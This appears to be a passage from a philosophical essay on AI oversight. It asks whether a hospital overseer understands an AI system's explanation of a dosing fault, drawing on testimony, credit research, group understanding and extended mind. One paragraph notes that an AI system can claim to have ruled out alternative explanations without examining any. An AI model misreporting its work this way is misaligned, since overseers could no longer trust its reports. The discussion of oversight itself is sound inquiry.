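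This is persuasive up to a point, but the comparison with Einstein is rather generous to Watson. People who study general relativity usually also learn Newton's theory and some of the evidence against it, so they can compare Einstein's theory with at least one serious rival. Watson has no rival explanation in mind. He can explain the death, but he would struggle to defend his explanation against someone with a competing one, and defending explanations may be a large part of an overseer's job.

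Even if Malfatti is right, her conclusion is limited because Watson does much of the work himself. In the Cardiff case he follows every step, and in the orangutan case he follows the whole theory and leaves only the comparison to Holmes. If Holmes had instead handed him forty pages of chemistry and Watson had understood none of it, he might still know, on Holmes's word, that an orangutan was responsible. But he would fail Malfatti's own requirement that a person understand the theory through which they understand the world. Her argument therefore doesn't support the idea that an overseer can understand something through reasoning she cannot follow.

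### An AI system in Holmes's place

In the hospital, the AI system could play Holmes. It explains the filled-in values to the overseer, who follows the whole explanation. It also reports that it considered other causes, such as nurses entering the wrong figures or a faulty laboratory machine, and found that none fits the evidence as well. If she accepts that report without checking it, she is much in Watson's position. On Malfatti's view, she has some understanding of why the overdoses happened if she has good reasons to trust the comparison.

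Watson has reason to believe Holmes because Holmes has a long record of being right. What could give an overseer comparable reason to believe an AI system is a separate question. She also has to consider whether the system compared its explanation with any alternatives. When Holmes says that he has ruled out a burglar, he has presumably thought about burglars, but an AI system can generate a claim that it rejected alternatives without having examined any. The overseer can often rule out alternatives herself, which leaves her less to take on trust. For example, if nurses had typed in the wrong figures, the errors should appear in the prescription records.

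It is harder to say who deserves the credit that Malfatti gives to Holmes. According to Colgate University, its philosopher Jason Kawall argues that people can deserve credit for the knowledge they produce in others. On his account, *direct* epistemic credit goes to someone who uses their skills in an intentional attempt to create knowledge in another person. If an AI system has no intentions, it cannot earn this kind of credit, however good its explanations are.

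The developers do have intentions, but they may never have heard of the hospital or its dosing program. They seem more like Federer's coaches, who can take credit for the player but not for a particular shot. A developer who trained the system specifically to find dosing faults would have a better claim to credit.

Perhaps, then, nobody deserves most of the praise. The system still differs from Heisenberg's passer-by, who merely set off someone else's thinking, because its ability to trace faults through code produced the correct explanation. One can attribute the success to that ability without deciding whether the system is an agent, much as one can attribute an accurate temperature reading to a good thermometer.

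For oversight, attribution matters more than praise because it shows where an error could get through. If the overseer followed the explanation but left the comparison to the system, her own competence doesn't protect her against a bad comparison. Responsibility is a separate matter. Approving changes is her job, so she would be responsible for the approval even if the AI system had done all the intellectual work.

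*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) similarly argues that a record of who contributed what cannot determine who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm, because responsibility depends on the obligations and norms of the setting. Users also don't always know what to put in the record. The paper describes research suggesting that AI may have little influence on a project's overall direction but more on small decisions, and users don't always recognise that influence. *Owning what one did not make* (2026) predicts that people who feel they had little influence over a piece of work will also feel less answerable for it, but it distinguishes this feeling from their actual duties.

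### How people assign credit and blame

In experiments, using AI generally seems to reduce the credit people receive for good work without doing much to reduce the blame for bad work. Overseers can expect similar treatment from other people. The experiments can't settle which of the views above is right, though, and most of them measure judgments about authorship or moral responsibility rather than understanding.

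In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) surveyed 155 employees of one large technology company. Each participant imagined writing a text at work with either an AI system or a human colleague and decided how to divide authorship for various contributions. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

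| What the partner contributed | AI partner | Human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote an equal share of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Wrote the whole text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Participants gave the AI system less credit than they gave a colleague for nearly every kind of contribution, although the difference for new ideas was not statistically significant. They gave both kinds of partner more credit for contributing content than for improving its form. All the participants had experience with generative AI, and they may have favoured themselves because the survey asked them to imagine being one of the writers.

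When people withhold credit from an AI system, they don't automatically give it to the user. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, analysed answers collected in 2023 from 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it, and rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved. When the post was helpful, Robin got less credit for using a standard language model than for writing it by hand, by 18.5 points in the United Kingdom, 24.7 in the United States and 11.8 in China. A programming error left no usable comparison for Singapore.

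When the post contained harmful disinformation, using the standard model did not significantly change how much participants in the United States or China blamed Robin, and British participants blamed Robin 11.4 points more for using it. Robin's credit largely recovered if the model had been trained further on Robin's earlier writing. Participants' comments suggest that some saw the result as a product of Robin's past work, which is close to the credit theorists' idea that a success should come from a person's own abilities.

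Robin worked alone with a tool, whereas *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of teams. The 1,801 participants read about a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two humans or a human and an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility when the other member was an AI system, even when they imagined being that human themselves. The results suggest that people saw the AI system as less autonomous, and so as less able to have done otherwise. The researchers did not preregister the studies. All four used bank loans, so the size of the effect could be different in a hospital.

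Other scenarios give different results. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged cases in which a human and an AI system were involved in hacking bank accounts. When the human had a medium degree of agency, participants put more blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a similar conflict in research on driving. One study found less blame for an automated driver when a human driver had also made an error, while another found more blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested. An overseer therefore can't count on people to blame the AI system for a mistake, though they sometimes might.

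The loss of credit could affect oversight more directly. Half of the healthcare workers interviewed for *AI in the Workplace* (Ghosh et al., 2026) expected to receive less credit once AI helped with diagnosis. One explained that doctors earn respect by remembering details that others miss, which would mean little if everyone could remember the same things. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on AI when an evaluator could see how much they used it. When the workers acted as evaluators themselves, they sometimes ranked a person above someone who was 10 percentage points more accurate but had relied more on AI. An overseer who expects to be judged this way has a reason to check more of the work herself, but also a reason to keep quiet about the parts she took on trust.

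## Whether a group can understand what none of its members does

Some philosophers claim that a group can understand something none of its members understands. This goes further than the case of Watson, who relied heavily on Holmes but understood the crime himself. If they are right, the hospital's programmer, its kidney specialist and its head of medication safety might together understand the dosing fault, even though each can explain only part of it. The idea grew out of an older debate about whether groups can know things.

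### Knowing what no member knows

In 1995 the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the crew of the USS Palau, an American navy ship, brought it safely to anchor after a serious malfunction. Boyd's *Group Understanding* quotes his conclusion that "no single individual on the bridge acting alone" could have done it. Many kinds of thinking went on at once, some of them partly outside anyone's head. Nobody on board had all the specialised knowledge the job required, and Boyd suggests that the simplest explanation for the crew's success may be that the crew as a whole had it.

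Another possible explanation is that each sailor knew one job, and the jobs fitted together well enough to bring the ship in. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* warns that distributed cognition is not by definition cognition by a group. For a group to think in its own right, the process would have to involve states of the group itself as well as states of its members. The Palau is a good example of people dividing up a mental task, but it is less clear that the crew as a group was also thinking.

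Alexander Bird makes a bolder claim about science. Bird, in *When is There a Group that Knows?*, asks whether scientific knowledge can be a state of some social entity, and *Knowing science* (2022) treats it as something the scientific community knows. Povich, in *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited*, defends this view with a list of conditions that Jennifer Lackey drew from Bird's work. Roughly, a scientific community knows a claim if the claim is true, the relevant scientists can get access to it, and the community has institutions that produce claims, weed out false ones and use the results in further research or action. The community's knowledge can then differ from its members' knowledge in both directions:

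- Dr Q makes a discovery but hides her results and dies. She knew something that science did not.
- Dr N publishes her discovery in a reputable journal. After she dies, everyone forgets it. Bird thinks science still knows what she found, although no scientist does.

Lackey objects that a community can act only through its members. If none of them is aware of Dr N's result, the community could approve a drug that depended on it only by pure luck. But anyone who knows something can rationally act on it, so she concludes that the scientists are only in a position to know. Povich answers that the community in her example acts only *in line with* the result, not *on* it. He imagines software that finds Dr N's article and passes it to a second program. That program recommends the drug to an official, who clicks "approve". The community would then be acting on the result, even though nobody was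 aware of it.

Lackey also asks what happens if most scientists come to believe the opposite of what Dr N found. Their shared belief would seem to cancel the community's knowledge. Povich thinks the forgotten article may cancel the new belief instead. The community could have searched its own publications, much as a person can search their memory, and a reliable search would have found the article.

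This may save Bird's account of knowledge, but it does little to show that groups can understand. An article on a shelf can contain an excellent explanation, but grasping an explanation means being able to use it to answer questions and draw inferences, and nobody in Dr N's field can currently do that with hers. Anyone who thinks groups understand things has to say how a group could have these abilities.

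### Three views of group understanding

People talk as if groups understand things. Boyd quotes a property company's claim that it "understands your needs and wishes", and a report in which a neuroscientist says that a working group at the US National Institutes of Health understands how the culture of science enables harassment.

There are three main views of statements that a group understands something. Nihilists say these statements are only a manner of speaking, because groups don't literally understand anything. On the deflationary, or summing, view, a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do. On the inflationary view, which Boyd defends, a group's understanding doesn't depend solely on whether its members understand, so the group may understand more than any of them does.

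Boyd argues against nihilism on the grounds that groups do the things that normally lead people to credit someone with understanding. A laboratory can explain why a drug works, and a think tank can apply what it learned from one problem to the next. People go to such groups for explanations and defer to them as experts. Boyd admits that this doesn't prove that groups understand, and a nihilist can reply that in each case some member did the explaining.

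### The trouble with adding up members

Boyd thinks the summing view can give the wrong answer even when every member of a group understands. In Boyd's example, two historians, Celine and Tamika, disagree about why Rome fell. Celine thinks invading tribes were the main cause, and Tamika thinks it was government corruption. Boyd supposes that either cause would have been enough to bring the empire down, so each historian has part of the truth and understands the fall to some degree. But they can't agree on an explanation or on what lessons to draw, and anyone who consulted them together would probably leave confused. Boyd concludes that the pair doesn't understand why Rome fell, although both of its members do.

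Boyd argues that the historians can still have some understanding, even though each is wrong to say that there was one main cause, because people can understand something partially while holding some false beliefs about it, as beginners in any subject do.

Defenders of the summing view have a better reply, which is to count the explanations separately. Only Celine understands the role of the invasions, and only Tamika understands the role of corruption. Neither explanation has a majority, so they can agree with Boyd that the pair lacks understanding. But this reply requires counting what members believe about particular reasons, which raises a different problem.

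Suppose that understanding why P is so requires believing P, believing two reasons for it, Q and R, and believing that P is so because of Q and R. Boyd imagines a group of three people, A, B and C, with the following beliefs. The last column adds the number of votes for each:

| Belief | A | B | C | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Q | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| R | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
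| P because Q | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| P because R | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| P because Q and R | No | No | Yes | 1 |

A, B and C could be the members of a hospital inquiry. P is that some patients got too much of the antibiotic, Q is that the program filled in a normal value when a test result was missing, and R is that the laboratory was returning results late. A is a programmer who hasn't heard about the delays. B manages the laboratory and doesn't know what the program does. C is a pharmacist who knows about both problems and sees how they combined.

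If the inquiry votes on each belief separately, P passes three to none, and Q, R and the two partial explanations each pass two to one. Since the inquiry has then accepted all of these, it seems that it should also accept that the overdoses happened because of Q and R. But if it votes directly on that full explanation, the vote fails two to one. Philip Pettit calls the first procedure premise-centred and the second conclusion-centred. Boyd finds them equally plausible here, though he allows that someone might find a reason to prefer one.

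Grasping an explanation means seeing how the reasons support the conclusion, and voting on the pieces credits the inquiry with a connection that two of its three members have never made. That seems to be a reason to prefer voting on the full explanation, but doing so makes the summing view look too strict. If a patient's family asked the inquiry what went wrong, the pharmacist could give them a complete and correct answer. Yet on the summing view, the inquiry understands the overdoses no better than if she had never joined.

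### Mutual reliance

If a group's understanding isn't just the sum of its members' understanding, Boyd has to explain what it is for a group to grasp something. He calls this the problem of distributed grasping. A group can store an explanation, perhaps with different people remembering different parts, but it is harder to see how the group can grasp the connections between the parts if no member does.

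Boyd's answer starts from physical grasping. A man falls into a river with a strong current, and a friend on the bank throws him a rope. The friend can't hold on alone, so three other people help him hold it, and together they pull the man out. The group could keep a grip on the rope and steer him around obstacles, though no member could have done either alone. So there is nothing mysterious about a group having a grip that no member has.

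Boyd proposes that a group grasps a claim and the reasons for it if and only if the group represents both and its members are in what he calls mutual reliance. He leaves open how the group represents the claim and reasons. Members are in mutual reliance when they recognise that they are contributing to a shared goal, here understanding why the claim is true, and that none of them could reach it alone.

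He illustrates this with two car repair shops. At Dependable Autobody, specialists in engines, brakes, wheels and so on inspect each car in turn. They know what their colleagues can do and trust them to do it. Dysfunctional Autobody employs equally good specialists, but they don't get along. They look at cars in no particular order, rarely talk, and keep redoing one another's work. Both shops usually fix the cars, but Dysfunctional Autobody takes much longer.

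Suppose a car makes an odd noise because of a brake problem combined with an alignment problem. Boyd thinks the mechanics at Dependable could work out the cause by talking to each other, explain it to the owner, and warn that other parts might interact in a similar way. The mechanics at Dysfunctional might get rid of the noise without discovering that the two problems were connected, so only Dependable understands the noise.

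Since the specialists are equally good, the difference must lie in how they work together. This fits with *Nonreductive group knowledge revisited* (Kallestrup, 2022), which treats groups as social structures that individuals realise, rather than just collections of members. It also means that Boyd isn't really objecting to double-checking, which is often a good idea in a hospital. The mechanics at Dysfunctional miss the connection because they don't talk. Mutual reliance doesn't guarantee that trust is deserved, so a hospital still needs some evidence that its specialists are good at their jobs.

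One-way reliance between members is not enough for a group to understand something. If the friend on the bank is a bodybuilder who could pull the man out alone, others may take hold of the rope just to look helpful. They rely on him, but he doesn't rely on them, so only he, and not the group, has a grip on the rope. Likewise, if one student does an entire class project, only that student understands the topic.

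Large groups need a looser condition, because people in a big laboratory may never have heard of many of their colleagues. Boyd therefore allows mutual reliance to hold through subgroups. A researcher trying to find out how a virus replicates can rely on her own team, which relies on other teams with the same goal. The whole laboratory may then understand how the virus replicates.

The noisy car is not the best example for Boyd's purposes, though. Somebody at Dependable has to tell the owner that the brakes and the alignment together caused the noise. If that mechanic sees how they caused it, one person understands the noise. If she is only repeating what her colleagues said, it is unclear whether anyone has grasped the connection.

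Suppose the hospital's board asks whether the overdoses would have happened if the laboratory had been faster. The laboratory manager says that the results would have arrived before the doses were due. The programmer says that the program would then have used the real values, and the kidney specialist says that those values would have led to safe doses. Together they have answered a question that none of them could have answered alone, about what would have happened under different conditions. Grimm suggests that grasping enables people to answer such questions. Someone understands each step, but nobody needs to have understood all the steps beforehand.

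Anyone who listened to that exchange would probably now understand the whole explanation. But a much longer explanation, such as a large collaborative proof in mathematics, might be too long for any one person to understand all of it. If groups ever understand what no member does, it seems most likely to happen with these long explanations.

### Who has the understanding

Even then, one might say that the group only *produces* understanding and doesn't have it. Boyd gives the example of someone who asks several scientists about a complicated fact and puts their answers together. The scientists were needed to produce the understanding, but only the person who consulted them has it.

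Boyd has three replies. First, unlike the person who consulted the scientists, nobody at Dependable understands how to fix an entire car, and if the understanding exists, something must possess it. Second, no one mechanic can do everything that someone with that understanding could do, since the brake specialist can't fix the steering. Third, customers treat the shop, not any of its mechanics, as the expert on whole cars.

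The first reply assumes that someone or something understands the whole car. But perhaps the shop only has several people who each understand part of a car, and a good system for passing cars between them. That would be enough to explain why the shop succeeds and why customers trust it. Boyd's replies are also mostly about understanding *how* to fix cars. Groups can do things that no member can do, so it is fairly natural to say that a group knows how to do them. Showing that a group can understand *why* something happened takes a further argument. Boyd says the difference is unimportant, but the board's question about the laboratory is a better test of his view than a list of successful repairs.

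Individuals may also be able to possess more of a group's work than Boyd's example suggests. In *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, Uygun Tunç (2023) proposes that individual experts can know what a collaboration has produced by means other than testimony. This account is about knowledge rather than understanding, so it doesn't directly show that an individual can grasp everything her collaborators have worked out. It does suggest that one person can know the results of work no one could have done alone.

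### Malfatti's climate sceptics

Malfatti argues for group understanding differently, by looking for a case in which a group meets a requirement for understanding that its members don't. In *Understanding phenomena* (2022), she distinguishes *endorsing* a theory, which her mediator model requires for understanding, from merely *accepting* it. People can accept anything that suits their purposes, as someone might accept astrology for an evening to entertain dinner guests. Endorsing a theory means treating it as a good way to find out what is true, so endorsement has to respond to evidence and fit with the person's other views.

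Her first example is a panel of experts who must recommend a treatment for COVID-19. Several theories of the disease lead to incompatible treatments. The experts weigh the evidence differently and can't agree, so they adopt the theory that is everyone's second choice, which turns out to be right. None of the experts individually endorses that theory, but the panel has committed itself to it, so perhaps the panel understands the disease and its members don't.

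Malfatti sees two problems with this example. The panel may have merely accepted the theory, because it needed to recommend something quickly. It was also lucky, since a different voting rule could easily have led it to a worse theory.

In her next example, a school's principal asks its science teachers to run a desk where students can ask about climate change. Privately, all of the teachers deny, as Lilith does, that human beings are warming the planet. They nonetheless read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, form a research group, and agree that the group should follow the scientific community. At the desk, any of them can use the standard theory to explain, for instance, what difference cycling to school makes.

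According to Malfatti, none of the teachers understands why temperatures are rising, because none endorses the theory that explains it. The group does endorse the theory, on the basis of scientific opinion, and it would give the same answers at another school. If the scientific community reliably produces good theories, the group is also not just lucky to have the right one. The group therefore understands climate change, although its members do not.

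Even if one agrees, the case doesn't show how people who each grasp only part of a theory could jointly grasp the whole. Each teacher already fully grasps the theory, and the group adds only the endorsement that they individually lack.

Malfatti makes the same concession in a note and offers two responses. She could change the story, along the lines of Boyd's account, so that the group can do things with the theory that no teacher can do alone. Or she could say that understanding has several requirements, and that a group's understanding is collective in one sense if the group meets any requirement that its members don't. The second response fairly defends her conclusion, but it doesn't help with the hospital, where each person is missing part of the explanation and nobody is refusing to endorse it.

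The group also meets one of Malfatti's requirements suspiciously easily, namely that the theory fit with the group's other views. The theory clashes with the individual teachers' whole worldview, but it doesn't clash with any view of the group, because the members have agreed to keep their private views out of it. Malfatti says the group therefore satisfies the requirement trivially. But fit mattered because it connected a new fact to many other things a person believed, and a group with hardly any other views can't make many such connections.

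### The case against communities that understand

In *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, Khalifa and Goldberg argue that philosophers don't need to treat scientific communities as subjects of understanding. Traditional epistemology treats other people as just another part of a thinker's environment. Khalifa and Goldberg reject this, because what one scientist understands can depend on what her colleagues have established and on the standards they hold her to. But they think philosophers can take these social influences seriously without adding that the community itself understands anything.

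They call their view fictionalism because it allows a statement about a community's understanding to be appropriate even if it isn't literally true. On this view, someone who says that neuroscientists as a community understand how hunger affects aggression should mean that at least one neuroscientist understands it. That person must understand it partly because of social factors associated with the community, and must have communicated it according to the community's norms, usually by publishing it in a peer-reviewed journal.

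Such loose talk is useful when a speaker doesn't know which scientist understands something, or wants to emphasise that many people contributed. According to Khalifa and Goldberg, mentioning the community most often suggests that its other members could now acquire the understanding too.

On the fictionalist view, it is appropriate to say that the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543, when Copernicus published his theory that the planets go round the Sun, even though most astronomers believed that they went round the Earth. Khalifa and Goldberg accept this and point out that one can sensibly add that few astronomers were in a position to appreciate it at the time. Many people would still prefer to say that Copernicus understood the orbits and his community did not. That preference doesn't refute the view, which is a proposal about how people should talk, but it makes ordinary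 speech weaker evidence for it.

Their main example shows how much a single experiment can depend on other people. In a 2020 review of research on aggression, the one paragraph on hunger draws on twelve publications with 67 co-authors. One of them reports an experiment by Fokidis, Prior and Soma, who compared three hormonal explanations of why hungry male zebra finches become more aggressive. Earlier studies, mostly of other animals, had made these explanations plausible. The researchers sampled brain tissue with a technique originally developed for rats and measured hormones with commercial kits. They also kept the males away from females, because other scientists would otherwise have objected that the breeding season could explain the results.

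The evidence favoured an explanation involving DHEA, a hormone that rose in the liver and adrenal glands of the fasting birds. Khalifa and Goldberg describe all this help without mentioning a community that understands, and they challenge their opponents to say what this description leaves out. Relying on other people's equipment doesn't make those people part of a collective knower. If Charles knows the temperature of his living room from a thermometer designed by Tempcorp, it doesn't follow that he and Tempcorp collectively know it.

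Khalifa and Goldberg use another thermometer to answer Bird, who points out that automated systems can collect, analyse and publish data without human involvement. If a laboratory thermometer posts its readings on a website, the team still doesn't know the temperature until somebody looks. In the same way, software that discovers causes only puts people in a position to understand them. Khalifa and Goldberg would presumably say much the same about Dr N's forgotten article.

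Collin Rice defends a communal and dynamical view of scientific understanding, and Jaakko Kuorikoski replied in 2023 that understanding is constitutively communal but not constitutively historical. This suggests that a community is part of what understanding is, and doesn't just help people to get it. But the community still need not be the one who understands, just as a player is the one who scores a goal even though scoring depends on rules that other people have agreed on.

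Fictionalism is persuasive for whole disciplines, but it doesn't settle the cases that matter most here, in which no individual understands. The fictionalist account requires at least one person who understands, so it implies that nobody should say a community understands when none of its members does. Someone like Boyd would want an argument for that implication. The finch example doesn't provide one, because Fokidis and his colleagues presumably understood their own experiment. Khalifa and Goldberg also don't deny that collective subjects exist. They claim only that fictionalism does at least as well as the alternative, and they take no position on laboratories or other small groups, so they don't directly contradict Boyd about the repair shop.

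### How much the group adds

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, offers a way to tell when talk about a group is only shorthand for talk about its members. He thinks that understanding something is having enough of the right abilities. What goes on in someone's mind matters, in his view, only because of what it enables them to do, and nobody can inspect it. He decides whether the abilities belong to a group by asking whether treating the group as a single agent, with its own beliefs, aims and methods, helps to explain or predict what it does.

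He imagines three groups taking the same carefully designed exam. In the Composite Class, people take turns adding their own answers to one paper. Some are experts and some aren't, so the result is a jumble, and it makes no sense to treat the class as one agent. The Summative Class gives only answers that all or most members agree on. Its paper is coherent, and one can predict its answers by treating the class as an agent, but one can do so just as well from what most members believe.

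The third group is the Expert Planet, where every inhabitant plays the part of one neuron in an expert's brain. The planet takes an exam and answers exactly as the expert would. The inhabitants' own beliefs about the questions don't directly matter, and knowing them would help predict the answers about as much as studying pixels would help someone follow the plot of a film. Delarivière concludes that the planet understands the subject, and that saying so can't be shorthand for saying what its inhabitants understand.

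Many people find it absurd that a planet could understand anything, and the philosopher Ned Block attacked a similar idea as absurd in 1978. Delarivière answers that the planet does everything that leads people to say a human expert understands, so anyone who denies that it understands must explain what is missing. But this answer will convince only people who already think understanding consists of abilities.

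On Boyd's account, the planet may grasp nothing, because its inhabitants needn't know that they are helping to answer an exam and so may not be in mutual reliance. Boyd requires the members of a group to recognise what they are doing together, whereas Delarivière cares only about what the group can do. Delarivière's planet is too strange to show which of them is right, and he leaves open whether any real group qualifies.

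His test is also a matter of degree. If a group only has rules about who answers which questions, it is fairly easy to trace each answer to a member. This becomes harder as the members divide the work more finely and change one another's contributions. Delarivière compares this to authorship. Someone who reprints *Hamlet* is not its author, but someone who built a coherent novel out of single sentences from many different books would deserve much of the credit for it.

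On this test, the hospital staff's answer to the board's question is closer to a reprinting of *Hamlet*. The laboratory manager, the programmer and the kidney specialist each contributed a step, and anyone could tell who had contributed which. Delarivière could therefore treat talk of their shared understanding as mostly shorthand, while Boyd could take it literally, as long as the staff recognised that they needed each other. On either view, if the programmer is away when the board meets, nobody in the room can say what the program would have done.

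## Whether an AI system and its overseer can form a unit that understands

If the programmer is away when the board meets, the head of medication safety could ask the AI system the board's question instead. The system can work out what the code would have done, and she knows what a wrong dose does to a patient with failing kidneys. Together they might answer everything the board asks, so perhaps they jointly understand why the overdoses happened.

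Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, call such an arrangement a "distributed system". They ask, for example, whether ChatGPT and a human who guides its reasoning step by step understand logic problems "as a unit", even if neither does alone. They want to make such questions precise but don't try to answer this one.

There are two ways an AI system and its overseer could form a unit that understands. The AI system could be a member of a group that understands, like the brake specialist at Boyd's repair shop. Or it could be part of the overseer's own mind, in which case she would be the one who understands, partly through software.

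### The AI system as a member of a group

Boyd's account of group understanding is about people, so applying it to an overseer and an AI system goes beyond what Boyd claims. The condition that matters here is mutual reliance, which requires the members to know that they need one another.

Suppose the AI system has the code but not the laboratory's records. It finds that the program fills in a normal value when a test result is missing. The overseer can't read code, but she knows that the laboratory leaves night samples until morning, so results often arrive after the dose is due. Explaining the overdoses requires both facts. If she and the system need each other's half of the explanation, they look like a very small version of the repair shop.

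Suppose the hospital also gives the system the laboratory's records. The system can then find the delays, connect them to the code and produce the whole explanation without her. She still relies on the system, but it no longer relies on her. She is like the friends who hold the rope for show while Boyd's bodybuilder does the pulling. On Boyd's account, she and the system don't grasp the explanation as a pair. She may still come to understand it by reading it, but that understanding would belong to her rather than to the pair.

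This result holds whatever one thinks about machine minds. It also means that a pair can lose its understanding because one member has improved, even though the other knows as much as before. Boyd could accept that, since a man who trains hard enough eventually stops needing help with the rope. But mutual reliance is a poor basis for oversight, because it tends to disappear as systems become more capable.

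But overseers usually contribute something, and some contributions could restore mutual reliance. Setting the goal doesn't seem to be enough. Asking a question isn't part of grasping the answer, even if the system would not have investigated the overdoses without her request. Goals matter more if the question is why the change is *right*. The new program makes some patients wait until a doctor sets their dose, which is acceptable partly because the hospital prefers a short delay to an overdose. If she has to decide on that preference, she supplies a reason for the change that the system could not have found in the code.

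The overseer's knowledge of local facts is a clearer contribution. Boyd requires only that members be unable to reach the goal alone "given the circumstances", so even a very capable system can depend on someone who knows how the laboratory works. But the hospital could end this dependence by sharing its records, and it would be strange to withhold them just to preserve the pair's understanding. And an overseer who forwards a spreadsheet of test times without seeing why they matter is only a source of data.

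Catching errors can also help, depending on the error. Suppose the system attributes every overdose to late results, and she points out that one patient's result arrived on time, which leads the system to find a second fault. She has then helped to work out why patients got too much. If she had only replayed the prescriptions and found a wrong dose, she would have shown that something was wrong without helping to explain it. Her signature doesn't contribute to understanding either, because it only gives the permission the change needs to go live.

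An overseer can be a real member of a group that understands something when she holds a part of the explanation that the AI system lacks. She is least likely to hold such a part when she can't follow the system's reasoning, which is when a joint understanding would be most useful to her.

### What an AI system would have to recognise

Mutual reliance also requires the members to recognise their situation, and *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) argues that language models cannot do this. DuVall divides Boyd's condition into four parts: a shared goal, awareness of that goal, dependence on one another, and awareness of that dependence. The condition does not include trust, which DuVall illustrates with four pupils who barely know each other and each learn a part in a scene from *Romeo and Juliet*. They have no opinion about whether the others will do well, but they know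 the scene needs all four of them.

DuVall then imagines a software team of three employees and a language model named Ringo, which writes the team's Java code because the company has laid off its Java expert. One employee passes requests to Ringo and pastes its code where he is told. DuVall accepts that Ringo depends on the others, and assumes for the sake of argument that it has a goal. But DuVall thinks Ringo has no sense of self, and so cannot recognise that *it* depends on anybody. On this view, the team can use Ringo as a tool but can't count it as a member.

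Without some requirement of awareness, far too many things would form groups that understand. A man who relies on a notebook would form such a group with it, since the notebook in a way depends on him too, because nobody else would use it. DuVall would form one with René Descartes, because both wanted to advance epistemology and neither could do it alone.

These examples show that some kind of recognition is necessary, but not that it has to be conscious. An AI system can keep track of what information it has been given and request what is missing. A notebook can't do that, and Descartes had no information about DuVall, so this requirement would exclude both cases. DuVall considers a similar objection and replies that dependence has to *matter* to the one who recognises it, so that they would feel a failure. On this reading, the mechanics at Boyd's dysfunctional shop fail because they don't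 care about the shared project in the relevant way. But the pupils don't seem to care much about theirs, and DuVall counts them as mutually reliant. DuVall answers that the pupils are merely indifferent, whereas a language model is incapable of caring. It is hard to see why an unused capacity to care should help a group grasp an explanation.

Even a pair that met all four conditions might not be a new subject of understanding. According to *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, saying that a group solved a problem implies only that several agents brought about the outcome, even if none of them could have done it alone. So the overseer and the system's need for each other would not show that they form anything beyond the two of them. If the system isn't an agent, the overseer is simply using a very good tool.

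### The AI system as part of the overseer's mind

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he hears about an exhibition, he looks up the museum's address in the notebook and sets off, just as Inga, whose memory works normally, would after remembering it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's memory. Their "parity principle" is that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

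This doesn't apply to every object people use. Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, quotes the conditions Clark later set out. The resource must be reliably available, and the person must typically use it. The information in it must be easy to access when needed, and the person must endorse it more or less automatically, trusting it about as much as a clear memory.

Pritchard doubts that Otto's notebook is quite good enough, because looking something up is less fluent than remembering it. Like the credit theorists, he ties knowledge to a person's own abilities. Those abilities can include technology, but only if the person has integrated it well enough to use it as seamlessly as their own faculties. Otherwise, the technology merely *facilitates* their knowledge. His example is an astronomer using the Hubble Space Telescope, who must know how to adjust it and interpret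 its data. At least at first, the telescope only facilitates the astronomer's knowledge.

When a tool becomes part of someone's thinking, Pritchard attributes the knowledge to that person, and he usually does the same when someone's thinking extends to other people. He challenges those who say a research team knows something as a group to show that its members don't just know it individually with one another's help. Anyone who says that an overseer and an AI system understand as a pair faces a similar challenge.

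Toon's *Where is the understanding?* extends the idea from knowledge to understanding. In Toon's example, a friend asks Barbara, an aeronautical engineer, why planes experience Dutch roll, a swaying motion that can occur in turbulence. Barbara remembers the relevant principles and facts but can't connect them in her head. So she writes down some simplified equations and sketches a tilted plane, with arrows around its wings, and then its position a moment later. As she draws, she sees how a crosswind turns the nose to one side, giving one wing more lift, which rolls the plane. Toon thinks nobody would hesitate to say that Barbara understands Dutch roll, although she needed pen and paper to make these connections.

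Barbara could work out what would change if Tom asked about a military jet with swept-back wings, so she isn't only following a procedure. Toon thinks she also uses her sketches to work out the explanation, not just to show it to Tom, much as someone who multiplies 567 by 843 on paper is doing the calculation there rather than recording one already done in their head. Other philosophers accept that thinking depends heavily on such props but deny that the props are part of it. Toon prefers the view that they are part of it, but doesn't claim to have proved it. For an overseer, this disagreement matters less than what both sides accept, that Barbara can explain Dutch roll with the paper and can't without it.

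It is harder to say where extended understanding stops. Toon imagines Tom at a computer, with the web address of an MIT course on aircraft stability. Tom has access to all the information he needs, but he clearly doesn't understand Dutch roll. Toon tentatively suggests that this is because the information isn't easily accessible to Tom, he wouldn't endorse it automatically, and he would take too long to answer a question.

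AI systems have removed most of those obstacles since Toon wrote. Tom could now get a clear answer within seconds, accept it without question, and read it aloud. He would come close to meeting Clark's conditions, yet he still wouldn't understand Dutch roll. He lacks something closer to what Pritchard requires. Barbara succeeds largely through her own ability to use the sketches, whereas Tom does little more than read an answer aloud.

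An overseer could use an AI system in either way. She might have it plot each dose against the arrival time of the blood test, then move one result earlier and see the dose fall, which is fairly close to what Barbara does with her sketches. But if she forwards the board's questions to the system and reads out its answers, she is in Tom's position.

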